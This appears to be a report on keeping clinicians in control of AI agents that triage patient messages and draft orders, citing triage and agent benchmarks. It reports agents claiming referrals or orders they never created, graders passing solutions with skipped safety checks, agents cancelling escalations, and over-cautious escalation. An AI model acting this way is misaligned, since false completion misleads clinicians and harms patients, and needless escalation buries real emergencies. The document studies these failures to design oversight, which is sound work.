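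In one study, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios and gave feedback on the system's decisions. On its own, the system was right in 8 scenarios. With the feedback, it was right in 12, as the feedback corrected four errors and introduced none. The doctors averaged 51.8% correct. They agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system had handled the safety risks correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to show how much the feedback would help in practice.

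The system asked for human review more often when its agents were confident than when they were unsure. Confidence here refers to the agents' assessment of risk, and the system had rated most of the cases with confidence above 90% as high or critical risk. An agent that is sure a case is dangerous should send it for human review. If a clinic's agents paused only when their confidence was low, they would miss these cases, so the clinic needs separate triggers for high risk and low confidence.

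The higher agents rejected 15% of the escalations from the first level to the second and about 30% of those from the second to the third. A second agent can usefully add pauses, but a clinic should not let it cancel them, because a case that one agent considered dangerous may then never reach a person.

### How the agent hands over a case

Suppose a patient asks to move Thursday's follow-up to "the week after my scan", and his record lists two scans. The agent has to stop in a way that leaves him no worse off and lets someone else finish the job quickly. It can do this in five steps:

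1. It holds the action, so Thursday's visit stays in the calendar.
2. It leaves no half-finished changes. Moving a visit involves booking a slot, releasing another and sending a message, and the software should carry out all three or none.
3. It passes on the evidence and the open question, including the patient's own words.
4. It names one recipient who is at work and has the authority to decide.
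5. It starts a timer and tells the patient what will happen next.

The agent's hand-over note could read: "Patient wants to move Thursday's follow-up to 'the week after my scan'. Record lists a CT scan on 14 October and an MRI scan on 29 October. Latest permitted date for the visit is 23 October. Which scan does he mean?" The scheduler can find out with one phone call. If he means the MRI scan, a clinician has to decide whether the visit can wait. If the agent wrote only "low confidence, please review", the scheduler would have to read the whole record.

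The patient needs a message too, for example: "Your visit on Thursday is still booked. A member of staff will contact you by noon tomorrow about moving it." Without it, he may assume that the agent has moved the visit and stay at home on Thursday.

The timer has to run out while someone can still act, so 24 hours is too long for a visit the next morning. The times in this table are starting points for a clinic to adjust and do not come from a trial.

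| Reason for the pause | First recipient | Timer | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear date or visit type | Scheduler | 4 working hours | Scheduling manager |
| Identity mismatch | Receptionist | 4 working hours | Office manager |
| Request to cancel a protected follow-up | Nurse | Same working day; the slot stays booked | Doctor on duty |
| Possible symptom | Nurse on duty | 15 minutes | Doctor on duty, by phone |

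If no nurse is on duty at night, the agent should immediately send the patient a fixed message with the out-of-hours number and emergency advice, then put the case first in the morning queue.

### What happens if nobody answers

In the procedure above, the agent holds an action until someone decides, however long that takes. If the timer runs out, the case goes to another person. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose "clinician review with default" for some clinical decisions instead. The agent shows the clinician a recommended action and carries it out if she does not respond within a set window. Their example is a standard medication increase that guidelines support. Riskier or more uncertain decisions would still wait for a clinician, while routine administrative ones would need no review.

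A reasonable argument for this is that doing nothing can also harm a patient, such as one whose blood pressure has been too high for months because nobody has adjusted the treatment. If the recommended action is usually right and a clinician can easily reverse it, waiting a week for a reply may do more harm than going ahead with the default.

However, a clinician may not have answered simply because they are ill or have 80 other messages. Suppose the agent proposes 200 medication changes a week and clinicians answer 90% of them in time. The other 20 take effect without any clinician having seen them, and most of these will fall on the busiest days. Singh and colleagues tested other parts of their framework in a simulation, but not these review routes. Prescribing law in most places would also prevent changes from taking effect by default, because a missed deadline doesn't count as a clinician's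 signature.

Using a default when nobody answers is easier to defend for administrative steps, provided that the default preserves the patient's access to care. If nobody answers a question about moving a visit, the visit stays as scheduled. If nobody chooses between two slots before the latest permitted date, the agent can book the earlier one and tell the patient how to change it. The agent should never cancel a visit, lengthen a wait or change treatment by default.

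### Confident errors, false alarms and full queues

A confidence threshold cannot stop an error that the agent makes with high confidence. Staff therefore need to spot-check actions the agent completed without pausing. If those checks find more errors than the agent's confidence implies, the clinic should require higher confidence before the agent may act, or make it always pause for the kind of case that went wrong.

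Lowering the threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. When the chance of error is exactly 5%, the reviewer finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. At 0.03%, she would find one error in about 3,300 reviews, and few people could keep reading carefully for that long. Utah's test of prescription renewals has also produced over-cautious escalations.

Staff can often remove the cause of false alarms without changing the threshold. If many pauses concern missing insurance details, the booking form should require those details. To find these problems, staff need only count pauses by cause each month and record the share in which the reviewer changed something.

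False alarms also fill the queue. An agent that handles 2,000 actions a week and pauses on 10% of them sends the scheduler 40 cases each working day, which take two hours to review at 3 minutes each. If she has only 90 minutes a day, she reviews 30 and leaves 10. After four weeks, 200 cases are waiting, and a new one takes almost seven working days to reach the front. A manager can spot the backlog within days from the age of the oldest case, but not from the average review time, which stays at 3 minutes.

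By then, R is much more than 3 minutes because it includes a week's delay. For a routine booking, the formula would give fewer pauses. If the queue may contain urgent messages, the clinic needs more reviewers or has to send the agent less work, because letting the agent act on those messages without approval would remove the delay but leave its decisions unreviewed.

The agent can reduce the harm from delay by pausing only the action it is unsure about. If it doesn't know whether a patient needs a 20-minute or a 40-minute visit, it can provisionally reserve the longer slot while the scheduler decides. The reservation should expire automatically, after a warning to the scheduler, so that a forgotten case doesn't block the slot.

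## Why urgency levels stop for a clinician

Triage determines which messages in a clinic's queue can wait. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower urgency level than her condition warrants. It can be fatal, and the clinic often never learns that it happened, so a clinician should approve every decision to let a patient with a symptom wait.

### How nurses and call handlers triage

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from I (most urgent) to V, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). A nurse assigns level I to patients who need a life-saving intervention at once, and level II to others the nurse judges to be at high risk, such as those with a possible stroke. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as laboratory tests,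 X-rays or intravenous fluids. Patients who need none are level V, and those who need one kind are level IV. Those who need more are level III, unless their pulse, breathing or oxygen level is worrying enough for level II.

The patient who gets short of breath on the stairs would probably need blood tests, a chest X-ray and a heart trace, so she would be at least level III. In an emergency department, the nurse would also measure her oxygen level and listen to her breathing, which an agent reading her portal message cannot do.

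On England's NHS 111 telephone line, a call handler who is not a clinician asks questions from a program called NHS Pathways. Each answer determines the next question, until the program recommends something like an ambulance or a visit to a general practitioner (GP). About half of patients then have a second triage led by a clinician, according to Sexton and colleagues (2025). Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* that the program may over-triage by design when it has little information.

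### Why under-triage is worse

Over-triage uses capacity. If a nurse sends a patient with a cold to the emergency department, the patient loses an evening and other people wait longer, including some who are seriously ill. But a clinician there examines the patient and corrects the error within hours. An under-triaged patient stays at home, where nobody examines her. If she gets worse, she may call an ambulance and be taken to a hospital that doesn't report back to the clinic.

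A clinic hears much more about over-triage than about under-triage, because emergency doctors complain about patients who didn't need to come but never see the ones who should have been sent and weren't. Managers who adjust an agent in response to complaints will therefore make it less cautious.

Overall accuracy also hides under-triage. In the Florida neurology practice, where 1.4% of calls were urgent or clinical, software that labelled every call routine would be right 98.6% of the time and miss all of those patients. A clinic needs to know what share of urgent patients the software rates too low.

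### Tests of language models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer service that, among other things, tells people how urgently to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 invented scenarios. They wrote each one twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone's opinion of the symptoms. They compared the resulting 960 responses with urgency levels set by three physicians.

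In the scenarios with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%), but sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The asthma results show that the service can get the same emergency wrong nearly every time. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Because the rate depends on which illnesses are tested, it doesn't show how often the service would miss an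 emergency among real patients.

The service used gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, in thinking mode. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the error rate of today's ChatGPT may differ from both figures.

The answer format may also have affected the results. The prompt, reproduced in the paper's supplement, required the model to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask questions first. Some of the under-triaged replies also included a warning to seek emergency care if symptoms got worse. In an ordinary conversation, the advice might have been more careful. But an agent that assigns urgency levels also has to choose one category, so the format is closer to an agent's work than to a chat.

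Other systems have made different errors. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that a decision-support platform for physicians tended towards caution. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online version of NHS 111. Both models recognised all five emergencies. NHS 111 missed one, an acute form of glaucoma, but recommended a call with a nurse, who could still have caught it. Both models over-triaged a kidney infection.

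*Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, an earlier study, reports the test closest to a clinic's inbox. ChatGPT sorted 140 of 150 invented messages correctly, but rated 6 of the 100 urgent or emergency messages too low. When the researchers repeated the test, it again sorted 140 correctly, but got 49 of the 50 emergency messages right instead of 46. At least three messages therefore received a different urgency level when they were sent again.

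All these tests used invented cases. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues find little evaluation of what happens to real patients after AI triage in general practice, and almost no safety data broken down by patient group.

### What the models overlook

The asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test had used a rescue inhaler four times and was still wheezing. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early warning but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A nurse on the phone can hear whether a patient struggles to finish a sentence, but a portal message doesn't show this, because nearly everyone writes in full sentences, even people who can't speak in them.

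More data doesn't always improve triage. When the ketoacidosis scenario gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. With laboratory results added, it under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses, and some of its explanations called normal potassium and kidney values reassuring. The numbers are small, but an agent with access to the whole record will nearly always find something normal that it could treat as reassuring.

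Patients also leave out information. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which members of the public under-reported their symptoms to language models. A nurse can notice a gap and ask about it, and an agent can look for some missing facts in the record. Sax and colleagues found that the risk of under-triage was 30% higher for emergency patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea (a diabetes drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar) and 37% higher for those recently in intensive care. Ordinary code can check the record for these drugs or a recent intensive care stay and flag the message for the nurse.

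The patient's own wording can be misleading too. Some scenarios included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others a false alarm. Where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, the level changed in 13.3% of responses with these remarks, compared with 3.3% without them. This is limited evidence that reassurance is dangerous, because 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, and nearly all the changes that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. When only one level was correct, the remarks had no significant effect. But most real messages contain some reassurance, as when the breathless patient mentions the stairs last, after her tablets and yearly check, as if they hardly mattered.

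The researchers suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. Rare illnesses and unusual forms of common ones probably cause similar trouble, because training data contains fewer examples of them.

A separate alarm for emergencies can fail as well. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. A clinic should therefore test its own alarm on messages that include irrelevant details, such as a normal blood count or a question about parking.

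### How often nurses get it wrong

Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They judged whether each urgency level was right by what happened to the patient afterwards, such as whether they needed a ventilator, certain emergency drugs or intensive care. By this measure, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%.

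The nurses' 3.3% can't fairly be compared with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the first is a share of all visits, most of which were not critical, and the second is a share of emergencies only. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses put 65.9% in one of the top two levels and missed the other 34.1%. The missed patients included some with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, whom nurses had put in level IV.

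| Who triaged | Cases | Rated too low, among the most urgent | Rated too low, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency nurses (Sax and colleagues) | 5.3 million real visits | 34.1% of patients who needed a critical intervention | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 480 responses with one correct level | 52% of emergencies (33 of 64) | 9.0% |
| ChatGPT Health, textbook emergencies (same test) | 128 responses | 0% | 0% |
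| ChatGPT, kidney patients' messages | 150 invented messages, first trial | 6% of urgent and emergency messages (6 of 100) | 4% |

The nurses did better than ChatGPT Health in both columns, but the comparison is rough. The nurses assessed real patients, and the researchers judged those assessments with hindsight, so a nurse could be marked wrong about a patient who seemed stable on arrival and collapsed an hour later. ChatGPT Health assessed tidy written cases that researchers had chosen to be difficult in particular ways. The nurses also used an older version of the scale.

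A nurse's mistake in rating urgency is also easier to correct in an emergency department, because the patient is in the waiting room, where staff may notice that her skin has turned grey. If an agent makes the same mistake with a portal message, the patient is at home and may wait for weeks.

### The case for letting software decide

With a human error rate this high, a clinician's approval does not guarantee safety. Rowe (2026) argues in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* that critics apply caution unevenly. He writes that nobody warns patients away from GPs, although estimates put diagnostic errors in healthcare at 10–15%. Software might also be fairer. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, though their test was too small to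 rule out a substantial one.

Without software, patients would often deal with a receptionist or wait in a queue. On NHS 111, non-clinicians with a script do the first assessment, and about half of patients never get a second one from a clinician. Requiring a clinician to approve every urgency level is stricter than NHS 111's practice and may be unaffordable. Pulse's *'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand* reports NHS England's argument that it needs AI to give patients medical advice because it lacks the money to meet demand in other ways.

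Some general practices already let software triage patients. Patients describe their problem to Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which assigns an urgency level and offers them suitable appointments. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new technology in the health service, calls it the UK's only fully autonomous system for triage and booking. This seems to conflict with Shaw and colleagues' statement that final decisions in AI triage remain subject to human review, though they say only that fully automated systems are not widespread. Smart Triage also works through the NHS App, according to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*.

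The consultancy Unity Insights evaluated Smart Triage at the Groves Medical Centre, a practice near London, from October 2023 to February 2024. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) reports that the system allocated 91% of appointments without any staff or clinician involved, that the wait for appointments booked in advance fell from 11 days to 3, and that 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment. Patients had previously competed for appointments by phone at eight in the morning, which favours people who can stay on the line over people who are ill. If these gains are real, some sick patients probably saw a doctor sooner.

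But this was one practice over five months, with no comparison practice, and it also lengthened its appointments from 10 to 15 minutes. Health Tech World reports that same-day requests fell from over 62% to 19%, but lists no count of missed emergencies. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports the fall as a 69% drop in same-day appointments. Perhaps many patients had asked for the same day only because they couldn't get an appointment any other way. Under-triage would also lower the figure, and a clinic can only distinguish the two explanations by finding out what happened to patients who were told to wait.

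Nurses' agreement with the software is weak evidence for a similar reason. Healthdirect, Australia's national health line, says its nurses agreed with AI triage advice in 83% of cases, according to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*. The disagreements in the other 17% could be about needless trips to hospital or missed heart attacks.

Smart Triage also differs from a general agent in that it applies clinical rules that Rapid Health defines in advance and maintains centrally, according to the company's *Service Definition* (2026). A practice can choose which appointments follow from each outcome but cannot change the assessment. Clinicians can inspect such rules beforehand and correct a faulty one for every future patient. A language model that interprets free text has no equivalent set of rules, and it may assess the same message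 differently each time.

### A device that screens eyes alone

IDx-DR, a screening device for diabetic eye disease, is the strongest precedent for a machine that makes a clinical decision alone. Its result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. The second result keeps the patient on the routine schedule without a clinician having looked at the images. An agent should not leave a patient who reports a symptom to routine care without a clinician's review.

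In the 900-patient trial on which the FDA based its decision, run at ten primary care sites, the device missed about 13% of patients with more than mild disease. Regulators could accept this because the disease usually develops slowly and patients are screened again within a year. The device checks one kind of image for one condition, and it gives no result if the photograph is too poor. It is not meant for patients who already have symptoms such as blurred vision or persistent loss of sight, who need an eye examination instead.

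A general agent has none of these limits. It gets messages about any part of the body, in any wording, often from people who are writing because they have a symptom.

### When software could set the level

The eye device shows that software does not always need a clinician to approve each result. That approval is unnecessary if regulators or clinicians have already approved a fixed method for a defined group of patients, based on evidence that includes the cases the method missed. A clinician must still approve every urgency level that an agent judges with a general language model. Such an agent could still help a patient fill in an approved questionnaire, provided that the patient confirms the answers and the questionnaire's own rules set the urgency level.

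Regulatory approval is not enough. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that triage products can all comply with device law and still give conflicting results, so the clinic should test a product on its own patients. By the 3/n rule, 300 urgent cases without a miss would show that the product misses fewer than about 1% of urgent cases. If 1.4% of messages are urgent, collecting that many takes about 21,000 messages, or 42 weeks at 500 a week.

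The clinic can collect this evidence while clinicians continue to decide. The software records the urgency level it would have chosen, the nurse decides without seeing it, and someone compares the two each month. Since nurses also miss urgent cases, the clinic should check which patients went to an emergency department in the following week and what treatment they needed. Sax and colleagues judged triage this way, and their automatic rules agreed with clinicians' reviews in 96% of 200 records.

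Better evidence may come from Britain. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation of AI triage in the NHS by the end of January 2027. The University of Manchester's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* describes a four-year study of another system, Patchs. According to its summary, it is not known how accurate the AI already in use is or whether it treats all patients fairly.

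### Raising urgency without waiting

An agent that finds signs of an emergency should not wait for approval. If a patient writes that his chest feels crushed and his arm is numb, the agent should immediately tell him to call an ambulance while it alerts a clinician. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary trip to hospital, but if the emergency is real, he may die during a fifteen-minute wait for a nurse.

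The agent may therefore raise a patient's urgency alone, but only a clinician may lower it or decide that a symptom is routine.

| What the message contains | What the agent does at once | What only a clinician may decide |
|---|---|---|
| A sign on the clinic's emergency list, such as chest pain now | Tells the patient to call the emergency number and alerts the clinician on duty | That it is not an emergency |
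| Another symptom that could be urgent | Puts the message at the top of the nurse's queue and tells the patient when to expect a reply | The urgency level |
| A symptom that seems minor | Puts the message in the nurse's queue | That it is routine |
| No symptom | Follows the written booking rules | Nothing |

Clinicians should write the list of emergency signs, and the agent should recognise those signs in whatever words the patient uses. The agent must also alert the clinician, because some patients never open its reply and others decide to see how they feel in the morning. If the patient hasn't confirmed within a few minutes that help is coming, the clinician phones them.

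The agent must also keep the alert in place if the patient plays down his symptoms. Suppose he replies that his wife thinks it's only indigestion. She may be right, but the agent passes this on to the clinician and leaves the alert as it is.

Raising urgency too often also causes harm. When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms, it over-triaged non-urgent cases in 61 of 64 responses. An agent that did this would move nearly every patient with a sore throat up the queue, where they would compete with patients who have chest pain. The clinic should count how often clinicians reverse the agent's alerts, and refine the list of emergency signs if most alerts are needless. Patients with none of the listed signs still go to the nurse, so a shorter list would delay some patients' care but would not leave them without a clinician.

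### How long the breathless patient waits

Suppose the breathless patient's message arrives at 10:00 on a weekday. Breathlessness on the stairs can be the first sign of an emergency, though it is not one in itself. The agent immediately asks her, in questions written by clinicians, whether she is breathless at rest, has chest pain, has fainted or has a swollen leg. If she answers yes to any, it tells her to seek emergency care and alerts the nurse and the doctor on duty.

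If she answers no to every question or doesn't reply, the message still goes to the nurse, because her answers cannot lower the urgency. The agent writes to her: "A nurse will read your message about shortness of breath and contact you by 11:00. If you become breathless at rest, have chest pain or feel faint, call an ambulance."

If the nurse hasn't opened the message by 10:15, the system phones the doctor on duty. Clinicians have at most one hour to decide, a starting point that each clinic should adjust to its staffing and patients. If nobody has decided by 11:00, the agent tells the patient to contact an urgent care service that day, gives her the number and notifies the clinic's manager.

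Many messages will arrive when the clinic is closed. Healthdirect reports that 69% of its encounters happen outside business hours. If the breathless patient writes at 22:00, the agent asks the same questions but sends the fixed night message with the out-of-hours number instead of promising a call within the hour. If the clinic has no out-of-hours service to refer patients to, it shouldn't invite them to report symptoms through the portal at night.

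During the day, the nurse reads the patient's own words. The agent doesn't suggest an urgency level, because automation bias could lead the nurse to accept its suggestion. She phones the patient and learns that the breathlessness began two weeks ago and is getting worse. She decides that a doctor should see the patient within 24 hours, and the agent offers the free slots in that time. The request to renew the tablets stays open until the doctor has seen the patient.

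## Why draft orders stop for a clinician

The agent has drafted two orders for the breathless patient, one to renew her blood pressure tablets and one for a blood test. Drafting orders is safe only if the software keeps them from taking effect until a clinician signs them, and if that clinician can see what the agent decided while filling them in.

### From suggestion to effect

| Stage | What happens to the blood test | Who may do it | What the software must block |
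|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Someone chooses a test of kidney function and potassium | Agent or clinician | A test on any record except the one the message belongs to |
| Filled in | Reason, date and urgency go into the form | Agent or clinician | Missing fields, impossible values |
| Held as a draft | The order waits in a clinician's list | Agent | Release by a timer; any copy on the laboratory's list |
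| Signed | A clinician adopts the order | Clinician only | Signing by the agent, or of many unopened drafts at once |
| Sent | The record system passes the order to the laboratory | Record system | Any change made after the signature |
| Carried out | A nurse draws the blood | Nurse or other trained person | Work on an unsigned order |

An order takes effect when a clinician signs it. Many systems send it within seconds, so a doctor who reconsiders a prescription may have to call the pharmacy. Record systems commonly exchange orders in a format called FHIR, which gives each medication order a status such as "draft" or "active". The agent's account should only be able to create drafts. The record system has to enforce this limit, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

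A "select all and sign" button defeats the purpose of the stop because it lets the clinician approve forty orders without opening any of them. When a timer runs out, the system may remind the clinician, pass the draft to a colleague or mark it as out of date, but it must never sign the order. The signature should also apply only to the version on the clinician's screen. If the agent changes a dose while the clinician is reading, the clinician has to see the new version before signing.

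Staff can also mistake a draft for a signed order. A nurse who sees a draft for "potassium, kidney function" in the chart may draw the blood while taking another sample. This mistake does little harm with a blood test but could do a great deal with an injection. Drafts should therefore appear only in the clinician's list, and the agent shouldn't tell a patient that a drafted prescription is on its way.

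### The decisions inside a draft

Suppose the draft renewal is for "Ramipril 5 mg once a day, 90 tablets, for high blood pressure." It contains at least four medical decisions: that the patient should keep taking the drug, that 5 mg is the right dose, that high blood pressure is the only condition that matters here, and that three months can pass before anyone reviews the prescription again.

Every field is complete, and the dose matches her last prescription. If she felt well, a doctor would probably sign. But she gets short of breath on the stairs, so the doctor may want to listen to her heart and lungs, record a heart trace, and test for anaemia and heart failure. If she has heart failure, she may need a water tablet as well, and some blood pressure drugs, such as verapamil, can make certain forms of it worse. The draft blood test checks kidney function and potassium, which is sensible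 for someone on ramipril but doesn't explain why she is breathless.

A doctor can spot a wrong dose more easily than a missing heart trace, because nothing on the screen shows the omission. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent AI output can omit critical alternatives and amplify false premises. Here, the false premise would be that this is a routine renewal.

A doctor who starts from a completed draft is also more likely to check it for errors than to work out what the patient needs, as they would with an empty form. Checking for errors is quicker but covers less. When a message mentions a new symptom, the agent should therefore show the patient's words above the draft and leave the choice of tests for that symptom to the clinician. The amount of medication to supply is also a medical decision. If the patient's tablets will run out before her appointment, the doctor might sign for two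 weeks' supply instead of three months'.

### Looking up data and placing orders

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on this work in simulated patient records. The test had 300 tasks and used the de-identified data of 100 Stanford patients. Half of the tasks only required the agent to look something up, such as the latest magnesium level. The others required it to change the record, for example by entering a blood pressure, making a referral or ordering potassium.

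Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 69.7% of all tasks. It completed 85.3% of the look-up tasks but only 54.0% of the tasks that required changes. Most models also did better on look-ups, though Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 52.7% of look-ups and 71.3% of changes. These models are now well out of date. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version of the agent reached 91% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to *Medmarks* (2026), that version has better instructions, built-in calculation tools, and a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. The benchmark has only ten kinds of task, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning those particular tasks.

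Even a score of 91% is little evidence that an agent can prescribe well. Only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, as Ghafouri (2026) points out in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, so an agent that never ordered a drug could still score 99%. The tasks also supply the dosing rule. For potassium, the agent orders 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 that the patient's level falls below 3.5, so a level of 3.2 requires 30 mEq. Applying a rule that physicians wrote is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent can choose a treatment.

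*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks closer to a doctor's work. It adapts 100 real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice. An agent has to find and interpret the relevant data, create the orders and write up the plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Its simulation carries out the orders, unlike MedAgentBench's, so the graders can inspect the record afterwards.

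| Model | Tasks completed, average of three runs | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once. On roughly three tasks in ten, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. GPT-5.5 was the newest model on the project's leaderboard in June 2026, and models released since may well do better.

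As in HealthAdminBench, an agent passes a task only if it gets every graded part, or checkpoint, right. These tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. An order that takes effect without a doctor's signature has to be entirely correct, while a draft that is mostly correct can still save the doctor time.

Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1%, creating orders for 19.4% and finding data for 10%. These are shares of the failures, not failure rates, but they suggest that a clinic shouldn't judge an agent's orders by how well it finds data. The agent rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often, its answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

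One sample task published by Liu and colleagues resembles the message about the stairs. A patient whose adrenal glands produce too little hormone writes through the portal about worsening fatigue and unstable blood pressure, and asks whether the current dose is adequate. The agent should review the dose, refer the patient to a cardiologist and plan what to do if the symptoms don't improve. In the run shown on the project's website, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

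### Typical errors

Ghafouri took correct solutions to MedAgentBench tasks and planted one error in each copy, producing 416 faulty versions that covered eight kinds of error. The table lists six of those kinds. It also includes duplicates and missed interactions, which were not among the eight, because any clinic should check for them.

| Error | Example | What ordinary code can check | What a clinician still decides |
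|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The test goes on the record of someone with a similar name | Record numbers of message and order match | Whether the order makes sense for this person |
| Wrong dose | 300 mEq of potassium instead of 30 | A maximum for each drug | Whether a permitted dose suits the patient |
| Wrong unit | 30 mg of potassium chloride instead of 30 mEq, about a seventy-fifth of the dose | Permitted units for each drug | Usually nothing |
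| Skipped check | Potassium ordered without looking at the latest level | A recent result exists, and the agent retrieved it | Whether the result still reflects the patient's condition |
| Wrong code | A different test, drug or referral | The code matches the name on the draft | Whether it is the right test |
| False completion | The agent reports a referral that it never created | Every order in the note exists in the record | Whether the patient needs it |
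| Duplicate | A kidney test that a specialist ordered last week | Open orders and recent results | Whether a repeat is worthwhile |
| Missed interaction | A potassium supplement for a patient on ramipril, which can itself raise potassium | A list of known interactions | Whether the benefit outweighs the risk |

Benchmarks can miss some of these errors. Ghafouri removed from 38 solutions the laboratory check that should come before an order, and MedAgentBench's grader still accepted all 38. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the agent checked a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium.

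False completion also occurs without anyone planting it. In PhysicianBench, when agents failed to create the right order, the main reason was that they described the correct action in the note but never created the order. A doctor who reads "referred to cardiology" has no reason to make the referral, so the patient waits for a letter that nobody will send. The software should fill in such sentences from the signed orders.

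An agent may also fail to notice that an order didn't go through. MedAgentBench returns a success message for any order request in a readable format. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent their agents' requests to the actual record server and found that it rejected some. In a live system, the agent should read each draft back from the record before reporting that it exists.

The same study ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. It used two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, each at a low and a higher randomness setting. At the higher setting, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one run for 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. For 26 of those tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not others. For 28, the content of the orders differed, such as the dose or the substance to be tested. At the low setting, the content never differed,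 although some orders still went to the wrong part of the record system. The other model, Qwen3-4B, never varied the content at either setting.

Both models passed fewer than a third of their runs, so the results are weak evidence of what a frontier model would do. But a clinic can easily repeat the test on its own agent. If the same message produces ramipril 5 mg on Monday and 10 mg on Tuesday, at least one of the drafts needs correcting, and a doctor who sees only one of them can't tell that they differ.

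Ghafouri also asked six language models to judge the correct and faulty solutions. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct solutions and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they saw the agent's actions and the data from the record, they flagged only 7% of the correct solutions and a much larger share of the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve their judgments overall and made them worse at spotting misreported values. Clinicians may differ from these models in how well they detect wrong drafts, but the result is a reason to put the potassium value and its date next to the draft, ahead of any explanation by the agent.

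Together, the models and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the rules covered much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted. The checker is still worth having, since a doctor shouldn't spend time on tenfold doses that a simple rule can catch.

### Orders from a recorded consultation

Some agents listen to the consultation and turn what the doctor says into draft orders. This should be safer than letting the agent choose, because the doctor has already made the medical decision and the agent only has to write it down. But doctors rarely say every detail of an order aloud.

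Suppose the doctor says, "Let's check your potassium, and if it's high we'll think about stopping the ramipril." The potassium test is an order, but stopping the ramipril is only a possibility. An agent that drafts orders for both has mistaken that possibility for a decision. If the doctor says "the usual water tablet", the agent has to work out the drug and the dose, which takes medical judgement even though the agent seemed only to be recording what the doctor said. It can also mishear "fifteen" as "fifty".

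The agent should show the sentence it relied on beside each draft order and leave the dose blank if nobody stated one. It should also list any test or drug mentioned in the conversation that has no draft order, because omissions are hard to spot. Ghafouri cites research in which AI judges of clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions.

Holding draft orders for a signature adds very little delay, because the doctor who made the decisions is still in the room and can check the drafts before the patient leaves.

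### An algorithm that prescribed to transplant patients

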